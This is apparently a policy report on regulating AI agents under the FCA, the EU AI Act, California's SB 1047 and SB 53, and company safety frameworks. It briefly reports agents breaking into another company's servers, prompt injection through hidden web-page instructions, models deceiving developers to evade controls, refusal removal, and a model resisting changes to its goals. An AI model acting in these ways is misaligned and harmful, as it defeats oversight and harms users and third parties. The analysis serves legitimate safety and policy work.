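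The FCA also said in October that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near misses. A bank that avoids reading its agent's messages will know of few near misses to report, so the duty will work better if the FCA is more lenient with firms that report themselves. The UK's data protection regulator already says it takes self-reporting into account.

### Should an agent perform at least as well as a human?

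Where the law requires reasonable care instead of a fixed result, someone has to decide how well an agent should perform. Reed and colleagues propose that it should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation, and they cite the "careful and competent" driver in British law on self-driving cars. The test is familiar, and a regulator could start using it immediately. An experienced debt adviser could read 200 of the agent's cases and judge whether a competent colleague would have done the same. She would reject the court threats without needing to know why the agent made them.

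Reed and colleagues add that firms already accept the risk of an employee going rogue and will have to accept the same risk with agents. But an employee who threatens customers might reach 30 in a day, while an agent can reach every customer in arrears overnight. If other banks use the same model, their customers may receive the same threats.

Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance each year of a serious failure in how it treats people in arrears. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks fail in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten use one agent and always fail together, the chance is 1 in 20. Each bank's own risk is still 5%, so its agent would pass a comparison with the staff it replaced. Real banks would fall between these extremes because they would set up the agent differently. Human failures can coincide too, as they did when many British banks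 mis-sold payment protection insurance. But a shared model could make banks fail together much faster, without any of them copying the others.

Agents that behave alike could cause harm even if no single decision looked wrong. A cautious human lender might cut the credit limit of someone who has missed a payment. If agents at ten banks do this in the same week, thousands of households lose credit at once. A reviewer who compared each decision with normal human practice would not object to any of them.

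The standard is also weak where people disagree about what good performance is. The bank could measure success by the money it recovers in three months, by how many customers are still paying after two years, or by whether they can afford food in the meantime, and two good debt advisers might disagree about the same file. Experts could check the eye-screening software against the patient's actual condition, but no such reference exists for a payment plan. Sometimes there is also no comparable human, because no employee watches 50,000 accounts and writes to each customer on the day their wages arrive. Reed and colleagues accept that most activities have no agreed measure, and offer their standard as workable until better measures exist.

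In some cases it would be too strict. Reed and colleagues note that society might accept a medical system slightly worse than a specialist if specialists are scarce. The same could apply to financial advice, since only 9% of consumers use traditional advice, according to Mills. An agent that gives decent help with debts outside office hours may be worse than a good adviser but much better than no help at all.

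A regulator could use the human comparison for individual cases and test for shared failures separately. For example, it could give every bank's agent the same 1,000 invented customers and see whether the agents fail the same ones. This test would only need a list of outcomes that nobody would defend, such as threatening to take people to court because their English is poor, rather than an agreed measure of human performance. Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests for the financial sector by the end of 2026.

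## The EU AI Act: autonomy in the definition and thresholds for general-purpose models

The FCA applies existing duties to AI, but the European Union has written a law specifically for it. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. It has separate rules for systems and models. An AI system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the rules for it depend mainly on its purpose. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are components that companies can build into many systems, and the rules for them depend mainly on how capable they are. An AI agent usually falls under both sets of rules.

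### A definition without a maximum

Autonomy is part of the Act's definition of an AI system. Article 3(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describes a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may adapt after deployment, but the definition doesn't require this. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows that amendments in 2026 kept the phrase about autonomy.

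The phrase requires only some independence from human involvement and sets no upper limit, so a program that suggests which invoice to pay first and an agent that pays invoices on its own can both be AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

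A single maximum level of autonomy would have made little sense in a law that covers both chess programs and border control. Without one, any limit on autonomy has to come from the duties that apply to particular systems, and most systems have very few. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

### How a system becomes high-risk

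The Act's strictest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some qualify because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that already needs an independent assessment. Others qualify because they are intended for use in one of eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

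*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. Both might run on the same model with similar tools, but the CV agent is high-risk and must meet the full set of requirements, while the note-taker has only transparency duties. Autonomy has almost no effect on this result. The CV agent would be high-risk even if a recruiter approved every ranking, and the note-taker would not become high-risk by running unattended for a month. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory work and don't materially influence a decision are exempt from the high-risk category, unless they profile people.

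Classification by use is harder for an agent with many possible uses. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a company might try to avoid the strict duties by describing its agent vaguely. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines to prevent this. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all of its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that the agent could easily rank job applicants.

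Even narrower products can be hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. An agent that trains a company's staff, for example, might or might not count as vocational education.

### What Article 14 requires designers to build in

Article 14 is the Act's main design requirement on autonomy. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider can build the oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

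Suppose an agent reads job applications, ranks the applicants and emails the ones it rejects. The table applies the main requirements to it.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the provider might build | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice unexpected behaviour | A list of rejected applicants with reasons | The stated reason may not be the real one |
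| Interpret its output correctly | A guide to what each score means | The same score may mean different things for different jobs |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that returns an applicant to the list | The rejection email has already gone out |
| Stop it, leaving it in a safe state | A pause button | The agent has ranked only half the applicants |

The overseer must also be able to stay aware of their own automation bias.

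Article 14 requires oversight measures commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use, but doesn't specify how many decisions a person must check. The overseer's abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate". A provider can therefore make an agent more autonomous if it also strengthens the oversight. The clearest fixed limit is on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

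For other systems, much depends on the provider's own risk assessment. Nannini and colleagues argue that when an action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable, a person should check it beforehand rather than afterwards. A recruiter, for example, would have to confirm rejections before the agent sent them. They also argue that the software around the model should enforce limits on it, because written instructions are a poor safeguard for a model that may have learned in training to evade oversight. An agent that only summarises email, for instance, should have no technical means of sending or deleting it.

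The rules for deployers are weaker. An employer must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and follow the provider's instructions. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the general duty to follow instructions requires an employer to set up complex oversight. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Melanie Fink's worry that the person assigned to oversee the system could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented.

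### When a general-purpose model has systemic risk

The Act sets a separate threshold for general-purpose models. All their providers must provide some documentation, but much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its possible harm to health, safety, rights or society. Providers of these models must evaluate them, try to make them fail, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

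According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A provider can contest this presumption.

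The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. Annex XIII sets out the criteria, which the European Commission's *Recital 111* summarises. They include the training data, the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to. In its published answers on the Act, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. So a model below the threshold could qualify partly because it acts well without supervision. The criteria set no numerical level of autonomy, though, and the Commission weighs them together.

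### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each parameter, processing one token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

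Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 20% above the threshold. If the company stopped after 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply, though users might hardly notice the difference between the two models.

The main advantage of compute is that a company can calculate it before training begins. The company in the example can do so from its planned N and D, though nobody can yet test the model's abilities. It must notify the Commission once it expects to cross the threshold. Compute is one of the few measures a regulator can use in advance, and US states have since adopted compute thresholds too.

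### Why compute predicts capability imperfectly

Better training methods and cleaner data let a company get more capability from the same number of operations. A small model can also learn from a large model's answers and gain abilities that would have taken far more computation to develop from scratch. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. For these models, N should count only the active parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters in total could still fall below the threshold.

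Capability can also improve after training, when a company gives the model tools or lets it compute for longer on each task. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that larger compute budgets raised success rates in cyber tests. Two companies could build agents of very different ability from the same model, even though the training compute is the same.

The compute threshold can also be too strict. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves, but the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. If the best models used 10^27 FLOP, the model in the example would have used about 1% as much, but the law would still presume that it matched them, and its provider would have to argue otherwise.

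Compute is a particularly poor guide to the effect of a modification. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the example model, the threshold would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The MIT researchers who removed the refusals from Meta's model spent about $200, or 0.004% of the estimated cost of the original training. A modification like this would fall below a compute threshold even though it removed the model's main safeguard.

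These faults are tolerable if crossing the compute threshold only leads to closer examination, but they would make compute a much worse basis for a ban. If a false alarm leads only to an examination, the company just has to do some extra paperwork and testing.

### How the rules can change

The Act provides several ways to update outdated numbers and lists. The most important is the delegated act, which the Commission can adopt without new legislation, although Parliament or the Council of member states can block it. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the compute threshold by delegated act when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Under a similar power, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*, the Commission can update the criteria for designating models, so it could give more weight to autonomy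 as agents improve.

The Commission must also review the list of high-risk uses every year. When it considers adding a use, it has to take into account how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it, so autonomy can influence the future list even though it has little effect on classification now. But the Commission can only add uses within the eight existing areas. If shopping agents began to waste large sums of their users' money, the Commission could not add shopping to the list, because none of the areas covers it. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

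This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable, since lawmakers did not need to know in 2024 what threshold would be right in 2030. The approach still depends on the Commission noticing a problem and acting in time. The Commission can also use this flexibility to loosen the rules. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt delegated acts specifying where some duties for certain high-risk systems may be limited.

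### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to assess systemic risk. That detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted over nine months with more than a thousand participants and published in July 2025. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or by other means. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign.

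The Code's safety and security chapter lists three kinds of risk source. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as planning far ahead or operating autonomously. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as resisting changes to its goals. Affordances are the resources and conditions of its use, including tools and the degree of human oversight. If a model can write malicious software but usually refuses to, giving it unrestricted internet access would make it more dangerous without changing its ability or its tendency to refuse. The chapter therefore takes account of agency, which a compute threshold does not measure.

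Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have to test the model with tools and as part of larger systems, because a single answer reveals little about what an agent might do over several hours. They then compare the results with risk tiers they define themselves, leaving a margin for errors in the tests and for future improvements. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model until they have added safeguards and assessed it again.

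The Code also requires a signatory to estimate, for these tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The signatory can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions. If a company has reached the second of four tiers for cyberattacks and expects to reach the third in six to twelve months, the forecast gives it a reason to improve its security now and gives the regulator a reason to ask how it will do so.

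This is more useful than a fixed prediction in the law, because the company can revise it as models improve. But the company defines the tiers and makes the forecast itself. Two companies with equally dangerous models might place them in different tiers, and a company wanting to avoid expensive preparations could set the next tier's threshold a little higher. Outside evaluators help with this problem only if they examine the tiers as well as the test results.

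The chapter also identifies risks from agents much better than it prescribes safeguards. It mentions ways to identify agents, rules for how they communicate and tools for monitoring incidents, but providers decide which are appropriate. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it doesn't discuss emergency stops for agents.

### Does the Act fit AI agents?

The Act never mentions AI agents, but Nannini and colleagues argue that it covers them, because lawmakers defined AI systems by their function so that the law would not need updating for every new design. An agent acts with some autonomy, infers what to do from its input and affects its surroundings, so it meets the definition. The Commission agrees that the existing definitions are sufficient.

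Gardhouse and colleagues accept this too. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) summarises their complaint that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice in five areas.

*Performance.* The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. That is hard to define for an agent that allocates scarce housing, because it has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and often no single answer is correct. The Act also requires robustness and suggests measures such as backup systems. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. A backup would not have helped, because no component had broken. As with debt agents, regulators could still test for results that nobody would defend, but such tests would set only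 a minimum standard.

Someone can misuse an agent by hiding instructions in a web page that make the agent hand over its user's password. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the attacks listed in the Act are older types, such as tampering with training data. But the list includes inputs designed to make a model err, which arguably covers hidden instructions. Nannini and colleagues also think the general cybersecurity duty requires providers to limit an agent's access outside the model.

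The AI Act's data rules mostly cover datasets that exist before a product goes on sale, but an assistant collects information as it works and may copy details from a medical email into a work calendar. The EU's data protection law also applies, and in February 2026 Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on applying it to agents. Privacy is therefore a stronger argument for enforcing data protection law than for changing the AI Act.

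*Equity.* Some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but private employers that use AI to manage staff don't have to. The assessment is also done only once or periodically, so it could miss an agent that gradually begins to treat one group worse. Gardhouse and colleagues add that well-resourced users may get most of the benefits of agents, a problem the Act addresses mainly through voluntary codes.

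Overseeing an agent with a stop button works well only if stopping is safe. If an agent has booked a family's flights but not their hotel, halting it leaves them with tickets and nowhere to stay. An agent may also act too quickly for anyone to follow. Nannini and colleagues would require confirmation before irreversible steps and let the agent continue with tasks that don't depend on the answer. This would work for travel bookings but much less well for an agent whose value depends on acting within a second.

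The two groups agree more than their titles suggest. Nannini and colleagues also find gaps in the draft technical standards, including for agents that delegate to other agents and for memory that builds up between sessions. The groups differ mainly on what happens when an agent cannot meet a requirement. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider may not sell a high-risk agent in the EU if it cannot trace how the agent's behaviour drifts. This reading makes the Act very strict, but a strict rule is not worth much if the provider, which wants to sell the agent, also decides whether the agent complies. That is usually the case, because among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems may need an outside assessment.

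### An agent that gains a new tool after sale

The Act deals with later changes through "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider and must have it assessed again. How well this works depends on who adds a tool to the system.

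Suppose the recruitment agent's provider planned for a calendar tool and tested the agent with it. An employer can then switch the tool on without the agent being reassessed, much as with changes to medical software that the FDA has approved in advance. But if the employer connects a tool that searches applicants' social media, which the provider had never considered, the agent might reject people because of their religion or pregnancy. That would probably affect the agent's compliance, so the employer would take on the provider's duties. Nannini and colleagues are right that the existing rules cover both cases.

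The rules work much less well if the agent finds the tool itself. Some agents can search an online registry and connect to services that nobody had listed when the provider assessed the system. Nannini and colleagues concede that this exposes a gap in the Act. The Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but the provider cannot have a contract with a service it does not know about. The company behind the tool usually has no duties under the Act, because it supplies neither the model nor the system.

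A provider cannot realistically test every sequence of tool uses in advance. If an agent has five tools and takes six steps, using one tool at each step, there are 5^6, or 15,625, possible sequences. A sixth tool raises the number to 46,656. The provider could instead use separate software to restrict the agent to an approved list of tools. This would keep the original assessment meaningful, but customers would lose some of the flexibility they want.

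The result is worse for an agent that was never high-risk. Suppose a personal assistant can read email, and its user then gives it a payment tool. It can now empty the user's bank account, which is an enormous increase in its agency. But Annex III doesn't list managing a household's money, so the duties that apply to the assistant under the Act stay roughly the same. Gardhouse and colleagues are right that greater risk doesn't bring stricter duties in such a case. The underlying model may have systemic risk, and its provider should have considered access to tools, but the provider won't know about this user's bank account.

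If a company instead starts using the assistant to rank job applicants, it has changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one and becomes the provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then share technical documents, known failures and some access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody should adapt its product for high-risk uses.

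### Enforcement and delay

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

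The high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and the EU postponed the rules in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that made the 2026 amendments. Systems in the eight listed areas now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Nannini and colleagues published their analysis in April, before the delay became law, but already gave December 2027 as the realistic enforcement date because Parliament and the Council both supported it. Until December 2027, the high-risk rules cannot keep a drifting recruitment agent off the market.

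The Omnibus also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for supervising AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore check an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would usually check a recruitment agent that a software firm built on the same model. If an incident involved both agents, the two authorities might have to work out together whether the model, the tools or the settings caused it.

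The AI Office may have too few people for this. It had about 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers and policy analysts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had 30 staff working on a much narrower set of risks. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone. Low pay makes hiring harder, since senior technical staff earn $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 at METR.

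There is still little guidance on agents. The Commission calls its views on them "only preliminary", though it has sought outside help with testing their safety and security. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 help decide whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk, but they don't explain how to oversee one. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the technical standards to explain this before the high-risk duties begin. They also want the AI Office to tell model providers which uses of their models in agents they have to foresee, how to limit the risk of losing control, and who is responsible when agents together cause harm that none would have caused alone.

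## Capability thresholds in US state laws and company safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers further duties once a model reaches it. Companies define their own thresholds under both the EU's Code of Practice and California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026. Congress has passed no comparable law, so most of the detail is in documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors write for themselves.

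### Regulating models that might be dangerous

In 2023 a group of 24 researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed rules for AI models not yet known to be dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) defined frontier models as highly capable general models that *could* threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The researchers did not think any model then in use had reached that point.

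One reason not to wait was that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers train it with more computation, but a particular skill can improve suddenly (some researchers dispute that these jumps are real). Users also discover further abilities after release. For example, they got much better answers from language models just by asking them to reason step by step.

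A released model is also hard to make safe. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people find wordings that get around this, and many requests are harmful only in context. For example, an advertising agency and a propagandist might ask for the same text. Capabilities also spread. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT with it.

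Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power stations, would miss part of the risk, because criminals and hostile governments don't follow them. They wanted developers to assess each model before release, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it.

Capability thresholds lead to rules of the form "if a model can do X, then Y must be in place". For example, if a model can guide a non-expert through making a nerve agent, its developer must have safeguards that withstand determined misuse and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach X, but someone has to describe X precisely, test for it and know that Y is enough. A model that can do X may still fail the test because the testers gave it the wrong tools.

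Nobody can test a model before it exists, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained using very large amounts of computation. They cited estimates that 10^26 operations might be more than had been used to train any model up to then. California's legislators later used the same figure in two bills.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the country's first frontier AI safety law. The table draws on the texts in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

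| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Developers | Anyone who trains such a model | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before training | Security, a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down | No separate duty |
| Before release | Test the model, and don't release it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessments |
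| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The main difference is that SB 1047 would have made some releases illegal, while SB 53 does not prohibit a developer from releasing a dangerous model as long as the developer follows its own safety framework and describes the risk truthfully.

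SB 1047 also had the stronger design requirement. Before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to stop the training and shut down every copy of the model under its control, a version of the kill switch that Chesterman discusses. The requirement would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded.

Both bills treat a lack of human oversight as part of the danger. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to harm on the scale shown in the table. It must do so in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might carry out, with "no meaningful human oversight", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

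For conduct that would be a crime, SB 1047 covered harm that an AI caused under only "limited" human oversight. If an agent stole a billion dollars from bank accounts while an employee glanced at a summary each evening, the oversight would be limited, but a company could argue that it was meaningful. Neither bill limits autonomy itself, so a developer could still build an agent to run unattended for a month.

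SB 53's planning duties are more forward-looking than its incident-reporting rules. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. For instance, a developer's loss of control of a model is reportable under that category only if someone dies or is injured. One category does cover near misses. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in doing so materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer would probably not have to report an agent that broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone or deceiving the developer, although regulators would learn a lot from such a case.

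The law covers models before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This is valuable because a company may give an unreleased model access to its own servers, and someone can steal a model before it is released.

### Why Newsom vetoed the first bill

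In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, so it would apply strict standards even to basic tasks performed by a large model.

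His objection about size applies equally to SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold. The legislature admitted in the law's findings that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may need to legislate again. His objection about settings is a case for regulating use, which works for a hiring tool but not against someone who wants to build a weapon. The biggest change between the two bills was the burden on developers. SB 53 imposes a lighter one, which makes an imperfect threshold easier to tolerate, as in the EU.

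Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about where capabilities are heading. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria fairly well, while a capability threshold does poorly on all three. The legislature would have to enact any change, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold on its own.

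### Other states

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed in 2025, it banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. The final version is much closer to SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of SB 53's 15 days, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

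Utah considered a similar bill, HB 286, which used the 10^26 threshold and added child-protection plans for popular chatbots. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Federal pre-emption

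By late November 2026, no federal statute had pre-empted, or overridden, state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts at pre-emption as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

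In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force could argue, among other things, that existing federal rules override a state law or that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating the task force does not by itself displace any state law. Congress has not passed an act to stop states from regulating AI, though it did pass one for airline prices.

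The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. The department's complaint relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before the court ruled.

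In March the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that it considers too burdensome. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) noted that this would need Democratic votes in the Senate. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, though states could still have regulated its use. In return, large developers would have had to hire independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

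In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose duties vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas that make up most of SB 53. In November, Trahan proposed a federal "floor" instead, which would let more protective state laws survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte has not signed on to her changes, but that she may go ahead without him. Democrats take control of both houses in January, which makes a federal floor more likely than a ban on new state duties.

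If the federal deadline for incident reports were 15 days, a federal ceiling would override New York's 72-hour deadline, while a federal floor would leave it in place. A floor is harder to apply to a state law that is stricter than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another, such as one that sets a 72-hour deadline but doesn't require audits.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would revive the shutdown requirement. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop their most expensive systems, and the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies a gap in the bill. It covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside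 structured testing, but the OpenAI attack used an unreleased model and began inside a test.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds but does not set any. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level it must also have them during development, because the model could do serious harm while still inside the company.

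| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attacks much easier to scale up, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or keeps producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

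Companies set a threshold for AI research because a model that speeds up research could lead to models reaching every other threshold sooner. The research threshold is harder to check than the cyber threshold. An outside tester can give a model a well-defended network to attack, but OpenAI's research threshold uses its researchers' productivity in 2024 as a baseline, which only OpenAI knows.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a different test before the company rewrote it in 2026. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and a higher one was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. The policy set no formal threshold for cyberattacks but committed the company to keep assessing the risk. The same model could therefore have triggered new duties at only one of the two companies.

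### What happened when models approached the thresholds

OpenAI first treated a release as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limits the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

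The threshold led to restrictions, and OpenAI began applying them before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough, and SB 53 did not require any official to agree. SB 1047 would have made the release illegal if the remaining risk was unreasonable, and an auditor would have reviewed the company's compliance. The safeguards also depend on OpenAI keeping the model on its own servers, because anyone who stole a copy might be able to train it not to refuse requests, as the MIT researchers did with Meta's model.

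Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it reached a capability threshold before its safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable argument for a company pledging to stop development only if it is well ahead of its rivals. If one careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take its customers and set the pace of development. But such a pledge gives little protection in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

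SB 53 was already in force, and it doesn't prevent this kind of change. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may discourage firm commitments, because a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking a commitment but none for never making it.

### Forecasting when a model will cross a threshold

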